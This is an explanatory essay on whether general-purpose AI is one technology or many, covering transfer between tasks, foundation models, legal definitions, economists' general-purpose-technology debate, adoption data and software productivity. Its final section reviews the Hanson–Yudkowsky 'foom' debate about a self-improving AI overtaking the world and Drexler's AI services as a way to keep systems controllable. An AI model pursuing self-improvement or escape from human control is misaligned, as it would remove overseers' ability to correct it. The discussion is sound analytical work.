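# Is general-purpose AI one technology or many, and does progress in one use carry over to others?

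## What would make AI one technology rather than many?

General-purpose AI means AI models and systems that can do many kinds of task. ChatGPT, the best-known example, drafts letters, writes computer code, answers questions about chemistry and describes photographs. Most older AI products did a single job, such as playing chess.

People disagree about how such systems improve. Many speak of "AI" as one thing that advances as a whole, so that a new record in mathematics is also news about medicine and law. Others see a bundle of separate techniques and products, and expect modular progress, in which each application improves mainly through work done for that application. Some of this disagreement is about facts and some of it is about words, because "AI is one technology" can mean at least four different things. (Economists have a further question of their own, whether AI is a general-purpose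 technology, their term for something like electricity that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts inventions elsewhere.)

### How developers make a general-purpose model

A model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training and only slightly from hand-written rules. Nearly all general-purpose models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training changes these strengths, which are numbers called weights or parameters, little by little so that the model makes fewer mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international organisations, divides the work into stages.

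Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. Developers run the network through billions or trillions of examples of text, code, images or sound, usually hiding part of each example and having the network predict it. Nobody has to label the examples, since the hidden part is the answer. The process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Developers then fine-tune the existing model by training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular use, such as radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model tries answers and receives a reward for the good ones. The reward can come from people who compare answers or from an automatic check. The method suits mathematics and programming because a program can test whether a sum is right or whether code runs. Finally, developers add an interface, safety filters and web access to make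 an AI system. ChatGPT is one such system, and it combines several models of different sizes.

Transfer occurs when an improvement made for one task also changes performance on another. It is positive if it helps and negative if it hurts. Pretraining relies on positive transfer. Guessing hidden words has little use in itself, but practice at it also makes a model better at translation, summaries and code. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, was easy to adapt because users could describe a task in ordinary words and the model would do a passable job of it. Its developers had neither trained it for this ability nor foreseen it.

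In the earlier era, AI systems were as separate as the tests used to score them. From the mid-1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation worked on fixed problems with shared data and a referee who scored the entries. Raji, Bender and colleagues trace modern benchmarks to these contests in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). A benchmark is a fixed set of data and a rule for scoring different models' performance on it. Face recognition got its own testing programme in 1993, and game-playing programs had their own matches. Chess engines judged positions by features that grandmasters had worked out by hand, and nobody could have used that knowledge in a translation program.

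Bommasani and colleagues describe how these fields converged. In the 1990s many applications began to use the same learning algorithms. Around 2010 they began to use the same network designs, and from the end of 2018 language researchers increasingly started from the same few trained models. Google Translate followed a similar path. It began about twenty years ago as a machine-learning experiment, and Yao (2025), in *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*, announced that Google now builds its text translation with Gemini, its general model. However, the Gemini family also includes a specialised audio model for live speech translation, which Google introduced in *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*.

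### Four claims in one phrase

In this history, "one technology" can mean that developers in different fields build models the same way, or that they use the same model. Two further claims are about what the models can do and what happens inside them.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Common methods: the same algorithms, chips and kinds of data serve every application | One training recipe works in many fields with little change | Each field needs its own algorithms or hand-built knowledge |
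| Common model: one trained model does the work in many applications | Companies move separate products onto one model without losing quality | Specialised systems keep winning, or a single product hides several models |
| Common progress: abilities rise together | Models that score higher on one benchmark score higher on unrelated ones; training on one subject helps with others | Some abilities improve while others stall or get worse |
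| Common mechanism: the same inner machinery produces different abilities | Damage to one part of a model harms many abilities at once | Researchers can remove one ability and leave the rest intact |

One of these four can hold without another, so evidence for one is not necessarily even partial evidence for the next.

Different uses of AI can share methods without sharing a model. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. It started from random play and knew only the rules. The algorithm, the network design and nearly all the settings were the same for the three games; only the amount of random exploration differed, in line with the number of legal moves. In chess, AlphaZero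 overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training. But the team trained a separate model for each game, and according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and reinforcement learning, a trained shogi network cannot play Go well.

AlphaZero also shows that abilities can improve together without sharing a mechanism. The copies trained on chess, shogi and Go all grew stronger, though they shared no weights and could not learn from one another. Each improved because it received more training. Someone who saw only their early and late ratings might suspect a general talent for board games. The same could be true inside a single large model. If developers add data and computing power for every subject at once, scores in every subject will rise, whether or not the subjects are related.

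Two abilities can also belong to the same model without sharing a mechanism. A model with hundreds of billions of weights has room for one set of connections that handles French grammar and another that handles arithmetic, with no overlap between them. The user would still see one model that does both. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models are organized this way.

Two uses of AI can rely on the same mechanism without improving together. Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of general-purpose AI "jagged", meaning that systems manage some hard tasks but fail at easier ones. They cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. The models may well use the same mechanism to recall both kinds of fact, but they would still do worse on Ethiopia if their training data contained far less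 text about it.

Common progress seems to be the claim that benchmarks can best test, but Raji and colleagues give a reason for caution. They examined two influential benchmarks, ImageNet for recognising objects in pictures and GLUE for understanding language, which researchers had come to treat as measures of general ability. They argue that no finite dataset can measure general ability, and that the tasks in such benchmarks are largely the ones that happened to be available. Scores that rise together across existing benchmarks are therefore good evidence about the kinds of task people have found convenient to test, but weaker evidence about work such as nursing or plumbing.

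### Five improvements, followed to their uses

It helps to ask which uses of AI would benefit from particular advances. Suppose within one year engineers develop a cheaper chip and a better training algorithm, train a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, compile a new medical dataset, and build a better robot hand.

The cheaper chip would help the most applications. As Bengio and colleagues describe, developers need computing power both to make general-purpose systems and to run them, so translation, coding, image generation and protein prediction would all become cheaper or better. The gain is largest for applications limited by computing power. A bank that scores loan applicants with a simple statistical formula would gain little. But a shared input is weak evidence that applications are one technology. The graphics processors that train AI models were originally designed for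 computer graphics, and nobody concludes that video games and machine translation are one technology.

A better training algorithm could help nearly as many uses, but more slowly. Bommasani and colleagues noted that by 2021 researchers were applying the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, to text, images, speech, protein sequences and organic molecules. An improvement to how transformers learn might therefore help with all of these. Each team would still have to adopt it and retrain its own model, just as AlphaZero was trained separately for each of its three games.

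Much of the dispute between the two views of AI is about whether reinforcement learning on mathematics improves a model in other fields. It should make the model better at mathematics. The same technique works for programming with different rewards, but each subject still needs its own training. Mathematical training alone might make the model a better programmer, lawyer or diagnostician if it teaches habits such as checking each step. If it teaches tricks for competition problems instead, it might not help in other fields, and could even make the model worse at conversation. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear how far gains will carry over to fields with little training data and no easy way to mark the answers.

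Whether the medical dataset produces modular or shared progress depends on when it enters training. If a hospital supplier uses it to fine-tune its own copy of a model, that copy will get better at reading X-rays, but other copies won't change. If a large developer includes the same data in pretraining, every product built on the new model inherits whatever the model learned, including a translation app that now handles doctors' letters better. Which of these happens may depend as much on who owns the data and on privacy law as on anything technical.

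A better robot hand helps with physical work and almost nothing else. It doesn't improve translation, for example. More progress carries over in the other direction, since robots now use foundation models to interpret an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" and turn it into a series of movements. But Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that progress on digital tasks had been hard to carry over into robotics, where the best systems still couldn't handle odd-shaped objects and unexpected events.

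Even in this small example, whether AI progresses as a whole depends on how much of the total improvement comes from advances like the chip and how much from advances like the hand. The mathematical training falls somewhere between the two, and exactly where is a large unknown.

### How wide is the category?

Bengio and colleagues define general-purpose AI as models or systems that "can perform a variety of tasks" and are not specialised for one function or domain. A general-purpose model need not be among the most capable of its time, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

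By this standard, the category includes much more than chatbots, though a chess program counts as narrow. Bengio and colleagues include image and video generators, robot controllers and some models that predict the structure of biological molecules, such as AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2, because people can adapt these models to several jobs. For example, a model that has learned to predict protein structures can also help to predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind, and design cyclic peptides, which are short ring-shaped protein fragments.

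The European Union's AI Act, as reproduced in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), instead requires a general-purpose model to show "significant generality" and competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks". Under the rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Exceptions are possible in both directions. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to ESM3, a model that works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins. Training its smallest version took about ten times the required computation, but ESM3 does not work with human language, so they conclude that it probably falls outside the law's category. They add that AlphaFold could fall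 outside it for the same reason.

A protein model can thus count as general-purpose in an international scientific assessment but not under the EU's definition, because the two differ on whether performing many tasks within biology is enough. Meeting either definition shows only that a model has many uses. Bengio and colleagues count both AlphaFold 3 and a chatbot as general-purpose AI, but it does not follow that improving the chatbot improves protein predictions.

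### The "vehicle" comparison

In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the best-known argument against talking about AI as one thing. They imagine a world where the only word for any means of transport is "vehicle". People there argue about whether vehicles harm the environment, with one side thinking of bicycles and the other of trucks. After a breakthrough in rocketry, customers ring their car dealers to ask when the faster models will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "AI" causes the same confusion, and their main example is the contrast between ChatGPT and the software banks use to assess loan applicants.

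In Princeton Engineering's interview *‘AI Snake Oil’*, Kapoor pointed out that generative AI, which produces text and images, has improved year after year, while predictive AI, which estimates things like who will repay a loan or reoffend on bail, relies on decades-old tools. That contrast is surely right, and it shows that the products sold as AI do not all share one model or improve together. A better chatbot is therefore no reason to trust a bail prediction.

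Coding assistants, translation apps and medical chatbots often run on the same foundation model, which makes them more like versions of one technology than separate technologies. Improving the shared model may improve all of them, though a feature built for one use may not help the others. Narayanan and Kapoor treat generative AI as a group with its own record of rapid progress. A product can also move from one group of AI technologies to another while keeping its name, as Google Translate did.

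### What depends on the answer

Forecasters need to know how well results in one field predict results in others. Bengio and colleagues had projections for software engineering, where tests are plentiful, but found few for other fields. If abilities in different fields improve together, the software trend is a rough guide to law, research and office work. If they do not, each field needs its own measurements, and a forecast of "AI progress" may apply only to programming.

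According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the Act governs AI systems by the risks of their use and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Rules for general-purpose models make sense to the extent that one model serves many products, because a flaw in the model can then spread to all of them, as Bommasani and colleagues warned. These rules cover much less of the danger if it also comes from specialised models. Qureshi and colleagues worry that one such model, ESM3, could make several steps towards a biological weapon easier.

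A health ministry with money for better diagnosis could pay for medical data and a specialised system, or wait for the next general model and adapt it. The specialised system is the better choice if little progress transfers from other subjects, and a waste of money if a great deal does. If a general model's abilities are hard to separate, a society that wants an excellent medical assistant may also have to accept a model that is excellent at hacking.

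## Does AI fit the economists' idea of a general-purpose technology?

Economists have argued for years over whether AI is a general-purpose technology like the steam engine, electricity or the computer. They mostly argue about how much AI will contribute to economic growth. But some definitions also require a general-purpose technology to be a single thing, so the debate is also relevant to whether AI is one technology or many.

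### The criteria

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the standard definition of a general-purpose technology in 1995. Many industries must use the technology, it must keep improving, and it must prompt inventions in the industries that use it. Electricity is the usual example. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, describe how steam-powered factories ran their machines from a central shaft, so the machines that needed the most power had to stand closest to it. Once each machine had its own electric motor, owners could arrange the machines in the order they were used, which helped make Ford's assembly line possible.

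Investment by the makers of a general-purpose technology encourages investment by its users, and vice versa. When makers improve the technology, user industries earn more from inventing things that depend on it, and their extra spending makes it worthwhile to improve the technology again. Economists call such efforts supermodular, which means that the more one side has done, the more the other gains from each further step. Low investment by one side also discourages the other. If chip makers wait for customers while customers wait for better chips, neither side invests and a promising technology can stall.

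None of this requires the technology to be one thing. Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar set a stricter standard in a 2005 book. *Position* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2024), a paper on common claims about language models, lists the book's four criteria. The technology must be a "single, recognisable generic technology", come into wide use across the economy, have many different uses, and create many spillovers, meaning benefits for other technologies. Only 24 technologies in history met this standard, including the wheel and the printing press.

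In their later review, Bekar and his co-authors also require that the technology have no close substitutes. They imagine that electricity disappears and everyone switches to the next best thing. Semaphore and a fast postal service could partly replace the telephone, but nothing could replace the computer. A felt-tipped pen fails this test however many uses it has, because people could use another kind of pen.

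### AI as a large technical system

Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, argued that AI did not fit these criteria. They said every AI product needs an algorithm, computing power, data and a problem setting, which is the environment the product works in and the actions it can take. For a self-driving car, the environment is the road and the actions include steering and braking. Each part has its own market and develops at its own pace. For example, big, established companies dominate chip making, while trade in data is opaque and people still dispute the privacy rules.

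They then ask who drives improvement. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's account, one industry makes the technology and many others use it. AI's customers, however, want several parts of the system improved at once. Carmakers want more accurate algorithms, because mistakes are dangerous, and faster chips that use less battery power. Health companies want algorithms whose results people can understand, and they need medical records that privacy law may prevent them from using. Progress in AI therefore tends to require several parts to improve together, and it is hard to say which of them started it.

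Vannuccini and Prytkova conclude that "large technical system" describes AI better than "general-purpose technology" does. Historians of technology use the term for railways, telephone networks and energy supply, in which many organisations run parts that have to work together. A part that falls behind, called a reverse salient, can hold back the rest. In 2021, AI's reverse salients were chips whose design did not suit modern algorithms and a shortage of well-organised data. Vannuccini and Prytkova added that AI had close substitutes. A company could analyse its sales or manage its staff without AI, and most industries would have kept running if AI had disappeared.

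If this argument is right, AI can still be considered one technology. People reasonably think of a railway as one thing because its tracks, trains and signals are of little use without one another. AI would have a similar unity, since a shortage of chips would hold back very different uses at once.

Vannuccini and Prytkova argue that AI had many uses but was not widely used. In American job advertisements from 2019, AI jobs made up 2.4% of the total in the information sector, the highest share of any sector, compared with 0.2% in health care and 0.1% in construction. They also cite a US Census Bureau survey about 2017, in which only 2.8% of firms were testing or using machine learning, and fewer were testing or using voice recognition, machine vision or language processing. These numbers were low partly because most American firms are small and slow to adopt new technology, and touchscreens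 and kiosks for customers reached only 5.5% of firms.

### What has changed since 2021

The spread of AI looks very different in a newer Census Bureau survey. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that the share of firms using AI to produce goods and services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The figure then jumped to about 18% because the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function. Under the same wording, the national share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. In health care and social assistance, it was 27.6%.

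Other counts are much higher. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of businesses in the payment data of the finance company Ramp paid for an AI product in September 2026. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI, but over a third of respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The Census Bureau counts each firm once, whatever its size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that the 18% of firms using AI last winter employed about 32% of workers. Workers may also use AI when their employer has no plan for it. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that 41% of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025.

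Job advertisements have become a poor guide to how widely AI is used. Using a broad definition, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* that roughly 4% of American job postings were related to AI, only a modest rise since about 2017. They take this as a sign that many jobs do not need explicit skills in generative AI. An office worker can ask a chatbot to shorten a report without being an AI specialist, whereas a company that wanted to use machine learning in 2019 usually had to hire a specialist.

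The evidence no longer supports the claim that only a handful of industries use AI on any scale, but there is more support for the claim that most of them use it shallowly. In May 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported AI use rates of 39.7% in the information sector and about 14% in retail. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of adopters used AI in no more than three business functions. The most common was sales and marketing, at 52% of adopters. Production, distribution and sourcing came last, whereas electricity eventually ran the machines on the factory floor.

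Another part of the 2021 argument is weaker now. Vannuccini and Prytkova described neural networks as tied to the task they perform, with rare and partial exceptions, and listed overspecialised algorithms among the components holding AI back. Foundation models have since removed much of that obstacle.

Whether AI has substitutes is harder to judge. Two-thirds of adopters in the study by Bonney and colleagues used AI solely to assist with existing tasks, so many of them could presumably return to their old methods with some loss. But early electricity had substitutes too, such as gas lighting. Bekar and colleagues think that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990. Computers would have failed the same test for years, so failing it now would not rule AI out.

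Even high adoption figures cannot show whether AI is one technology. Until late 2025, the Census question listed machine learning, language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition among its examples of AI, so a bank with a fraud filter and a florist with a chatbot would both have answered yes.

### Electricity was also a system of parts

Rogers and Luccioni object that language models fail the first of the four criteria because they are not a single generic technology. Even the term "large language model" has no agreed definition. They propose one with three conditions: the model can generate text, its developers trained it on a large collection of text (they suggest at least a billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words), and people use what it has learned for other tasks. This definition covers the models behind ChatGPT, but also BERT, a 2018 model that developers usually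 fine-tune for each task, and even older models that predict the next word from counts of short word sequences.

Electricity was not a single device either. Bekar and colleagues list the dynamo, alternator, rotary converter, transformer and transmission line, and say that none of them was the critical invention. They count the knowledge of how to generate and distribute electric power, which grew over many decades, as the general-purpose technology. Their definition therefore allows for "a single technology, or closely related group of technologies".

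This reply also weakens the case for moving AI into a different category. Bekar and colleagues expect a general-purpose technology to develop together with a cluster of supporting technologies that improve one another. Computers, for example, help engineers design the chips that go into better computers. Vannuccini and Prytkova describe something similar for AI. They also give energy supply as an example of a large technical system. If electricity can be both a large technical system and a general-purpose technology, so can AI.

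The comparison with electricity fits only some AI products, though. Dynamos, transformers and cables all help to deliver one product, electric current, which any suitable appliance can use. Similarly, chips, data and algorithms combine to produce one trained model that many applications can use. But the chatbot and the loan software that Narayanan and Kapoor contrasted have no such product in common. The reply therefore works well for foundation models and the products built on them, but badly for the whole range of products that companies sell as AI. Another weakness is that, with a loose enough definition of "closely related", almost any collection of inventions would count as a single technology.

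BERT and the models behind ChatGPT share the transformer design and learn from large amounts of text before anyone adapts them. They seem at least as closely related as a dynamo and an electrical transformer. The word-counting models fit much less well, but few people mean them when they call AI a general-purpose technology.

### Overlapping patents

Patents offer another way to see how closely the branches of AI are related. If speech recognition, computer vision and planning are separate technologies, their patents should mostly fall into separate categories. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, tested how well a language model could sort patents into eight subfields, but dropped evolutionary computation for lack of examples. The other seven were machine learning, language processing, speech, vision, planning, knowledge processing and hardware.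 They used hand-labelled patents to train a separate classifier for each subfield, so one patent could belong to several.

Fang and colleagues then applied the classifiers to patents granted in the United States from 1976 to 2023 and in China from 2010 to 2023. Of the AI patents they found, 46% of those granted in the United States and 49% of those granted in China fell into two or more subfields. They see this as a sign that AI is interdisciplinary.

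A patent can fall into two AI subfields without being evidence that AI is one technology. For example, the inventor of a robot that obeys spoken orders may have joined a speech recogniser to a separate planning program, or may have used a single network that turns the sound of the order directly into movements. A classifier could label both patents as speech and planning, but only the single network suggests that the two abilities belong together.

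Some of the overlap also exists because the categories are different kinds of things. Machine learning is a method, vision is a kind of task and hardware is equipment. A patent on recognising faces with machine learning can therefore count under both machine learning and vision, even though it applies one method to one task.

The patents that stay in one subfield are no better as evidence that the technologies are separate. A better way to train neural networks might be classified only as machine learning and still improve speech, vision and planning. It is also hard to say whether 46% is a lot without knowing how often patents in chemistry or car making cross similar boundaries.

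An earlier study, *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (Leusin, Jindra and Hain, 2021), examined AI patents from 1974 to 2018 and measured how often pairs of technologies appeared together compared with chance. AI as a whole became more closely related over time, but inventions in its core technologies grew more distinct from each other. Both patent studies mostly cover the years before companies built large numbers of products on shared language models, so they offer little evidence about what those models changed.

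### The users' share of the work

A general-purpose technology usually benefits its users only after they make complementary investments, meaning the other things they must buy, learn or reorganise. Factories that kept their old layouts, for example, gained less from electric motors. Users of AI may have to clean up their records, train staff, change who checks what, and redesign products.

In software development, AI has sped up one step but not the others. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately.

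The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work alone on an assigned task. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, which are saved bundles of changes, by about 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents to 180%. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%.

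Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which software passes through a series of stages. At each stage, people have to work on the output of the stage before, for example by reviewing the code or deciding whether to launch it. The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, production needs the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of earlier stages and human effort, so extra code is a poor substitute for the people who work on it.

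A simple example shows how tight a limit this sets. Let A be the amount of code that reaches a stage and H the human effort there, give the two equal weight, and start both at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula for the stage's output is:

Output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI doubles the code while human effort stays the same, output rises by about 21%. Even with unlimited code, output rises by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but output has a ceiling under any weights as long as the elasticity of substitution is below one and some human effort remains necessary.

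Customers are another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four large marketplaces, but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months. Either many of the new apps are poor or people need time to discover them. The study covers little of the software that companies write for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly. Its numbers may not carry over to other fields, since software is the most advanced application of generative AI. Still, modest errors would not eliminate the large gap between writing and releasing software.

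The result also counts against one of Vannuccini and Prytkova's reasons for treating AI as a special case. They thought delays in using AI came mainly from its suppliers, who had to find data, chips and skilled staff, whereas delays with general-purpose technologies came from users, who had to reorganise. In software, much of the delay now comes from users. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises firms to try smaller teams and move people towards merging, releasing and maintaining software. Factory owners had much the same problem of reorganising work when they adopted electric motors.

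Industries can share a technology but benefit from it at different times. The same model might help a programmer, a lawyer and a radiologist in the same month, but code review, court procedure and hospital rules would each need their own changes. Slow output growth in one industry is therefore weak evidence that the model is bad at that industry's tasks.

Slow adaptation may also help explain the findings of *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. It found that 69% of firms used AI, yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Another possible explanation is light use, since the executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. That would have small effects even in a firm that had reorganised perfectly.

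### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope?

Baily and colleagues compare three inventions to show the kinds of economic effect AI might have. The light bulb made work safer and easier, and productivity grew faster as electric light spread. Once nearly every workplace had it, the extra growth ended, but productivity stayed higher. The dynamo, which generates electricity, had a longer effect because it kept improving and led to new products and new ways of organising factories. The microscope made research more efficient. Such a tool, which economists call an invention of a method of invention, can raise growth for even longer because it makes later discoveries cheaper.

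Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. Its use was spreading, and it had already led to programming assistants, software that drafts clinical notes and tools for electricity grid operators. The core technology was also improving quickly, with better algorithms halving the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024. Baily and colleagues deliberately left out other kinds of AI, so their conclusion applies only to generative AI, the family of AI technologies for which the comparison with electricity works best.

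Vannuccini and Prytkova had also noticed that AI can help with research, but they took this as a reason to doubt that it was a general-purpose technology. Baily and colleagues see no conflict between being a general-purpose technology and being a research tool. They seem to be right, since computers have served as both everyday tools and scientific instruments.

Under the microscope comparison, fields can also advance together without having much in common. If AI helps both chemists and chip designers search through possible designs, a better model could speed up both fields in the same year, even if nothing in chemistry is useful for designing chips. The two fields could still gain at very different rates, because the chemists would still need laboratories and the chip designers would still need factories.

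## Why did some expect many separate AI services, and what did shared models change?

Before large language models dominated much of the field, people who wrote about advanced AI disagreed on whether it would arrive as one system or many. They cared mainly because a single system far ahead of all others might be impossible to control, while thousands of competing systems could keep one another in check. To defend either forecast, they had to explain how AI improves and how many jobs one system can sensibly do.

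### Hanson's many small tools

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, began arguing about this in the late 2000s with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who shared a blog with him. Yudkowsky thought that one AI system might learn to improve itself and quickly overtake the rest of the world, a scenario called "foom". Hanson expected AI to improve gradually and in many places at once.

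For Hanson, the dispute depended on whether AI progress is lumpy, meaning that a few large advances supply most of the gains. A team that finds a large advance may leap ahead of everyone else, while a small advance doesn't give anyone much of a lead. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that research on innovation mostly supports the view that progress comes in small pieces. One of his examples was the best locomotive of each period since about 1800. Speed or efficiency sometimes jumped from one to the next, but the biggest jumps make up a small fraction of the total improvement. Big ideas also need many small ones to make them work, which spreads their benefits over time.

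Hanson applied the same reasoning to intelligence. Companies and schools get most of their value from tools and skills with specific uses, and he thought brains do too. On this view, people are smart because they have many tools that are not fully general and use several for each task. He suggested that people who expect a great breakthrough imagine someone like the mathematician John von Neumann as better than others in five basic ways rather than in 100,000 small ones. If intelligence had only five parts, discovering any one of them would be a great breakthrough.

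*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, takes a similar view of sudden jumps. It measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in any technology, and the group had verified around five. The group also considered the argument that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, so finding it would bring enormous progress at once. It replied that people have invented many simple things without causing such jumps. But most simple inventions do one job, so they may be a poor guide to an invention that does thousands.

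In the 2019 interview, Hanson also said that human-level AI was at least a century away. That forecast does not follow just from AI improving in small steps, because small steps can come quickly. A hundred successive improvements of 5% multiply to a 131-fold gain, whether they take a century or a year.

### AlphaGo Zero and the citation test

Yudkowsky's best example came in 2017, when AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's forerunner of AlphaZero, also learned Go by self-play. It used none of what people had learned about the game over many centuries, and within weeks it played better than earlier versions that had studied human games. Hanson had expected AI to need a great many separate pieces of knowledge, but in Go one general method replaced a huge store of them.

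Hanson answered that we should expect an occasional large advance even if most advances are small. One large earthquake, for example, should not greatly change estimates of how often large earthquakes happen. He said that two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence. In the interview with AI Impacts, he accepted that AlphaGo, the program's predecessor, was a large advance, but thought it no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

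This answer is reasonable but hard to disprove without a way to measure the size of advances. Hanson proposed counting citations, the references that later papers make to earlier ones. Bigger advances should attract more citations, so if progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually concentrated on a few papers. He expected them to be about as concentrated as in other fields, since the distribution of citations is almost the same in most disciplines after adjusting for each field's average.

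But the curve may reflect how researchers cite rather than how much each discovery is worth. Suppose the best paper in one field is a thousand times as valuable as the tenth best, while in another field it is only twice as valuable. If researchers in both fields cite the best paper ten times as often as the tenth, the two fields will look equally lumpy. Hanson noticed this possibility but thought it unlikely. In the interview he said that even mathematics, where a few core results seem very powerful, has the same citation curve as other fields. He took this as evidence that mathematics is no lumpier than they are, but it could equally mean that citations do not measure lumpiness. A more direct test would measure how much each advance improved AI, which researchers have since tried to do.

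### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, gave a fuller account of a world with many AI systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He called it comprehensive AI services. A service performs a task, such as translating a document or recognising a face. As AI improves, services cover more tasks, until together they can do nearly anything. One of these services develops new ones. The whole collection then has general intelligence, because it can take on any new task, even if each service does only one job.

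In Drexler's version of AI self-improvement, AI tools speed up AI research, the research produces better tools, and people continue to direct the work. Unlike in the usual story, no system has to rewrite itself. By the time anyone could build a powerful self-modifying agent, services that could do the same things would already exist, so the agent would add little value.

Hanson reviewed the report in *How Lumpy AI Services?* and pointed out that Drexler's argument was different from his own. Hanson had written about the lumpiness of innovation, or how much improvement arrives at once. Drexler was writing about lumpy tasks, in which one system has to do a large part of the work because splitting it would be inefficient.

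Either kind of lumpiness can occur without the other. AlphaGo Zero was a large advance in method, but it could only play Go. A smartphone replaces a camera, a map and an alarm clock, though most of its parts improved gradually. An AI model could likewise take over thousands of jobs through a long series of small improvements. Hanson would then be right that innovation is mostly gradual, even if Drexler was wrong to expect many separate services.

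Splitting up tasks can cause delays. Drexler wanted people to divide a goal such as curing cancer into narrower goals and check that each was safe. Peter McCluskey, whom Hanson quotes, thought this might delay a cure by hours or months compared with using a single agent. He had not found a realistic case where the delay would give people a strong reason to use the agent, but the cancer example came close enough to unsettle him.

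### Should one system do many jobs?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that engineers usually get better results when they don't design a system's parts themselves. In end-to-end training, one network turns the raw input into the final answer, and training determines the steps in between. According to the passage that Hanson quotes, this approach already worked better than designed systems in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be overtaking them in robotics. Shah agreed that separate services would come first, because designed systems need less computing power, but he expected a single general agent to do better at most tasks once someone could build one.

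Drexler's report gives a partial answer by arguing that end-to-end training is powerful but limited in scope, so developers could train each service that way and then combine the services. The disagreement is therefore about how broad a single service should be.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo explained why AI services might become broader. People use mostly the same mental abilities for most of their tasks. If many AI services also need similar abilities, merging the services would probably be more efficient than building the same abilities again for each one.

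Ngo also thought that many tasks do not divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he changed it as he wrote. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He accepted that a general AI might have separate modules inside it. What he doubted was that people could design the modules and their connections as well as training could. (Whether trained models do contain separable parts is a question for experiments on their internals.)

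Hanson answered such critics with the economics of firms. Most scholars today think size has drawbacks as well as benefits, so they reject Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels's prediction that a few giant companies would take over each industry and eventually the economy. A company tends to make something itself when the work must fit closely with its main decisions, or when it is hard to write a good contract with a supplier. Otherwise it does better to buy from others. Hanson expected AI services to stay separate for similar reasons. He also thought his critics were repeating a beginner's mistake by greatly underestimating how much internal structure large programs need.

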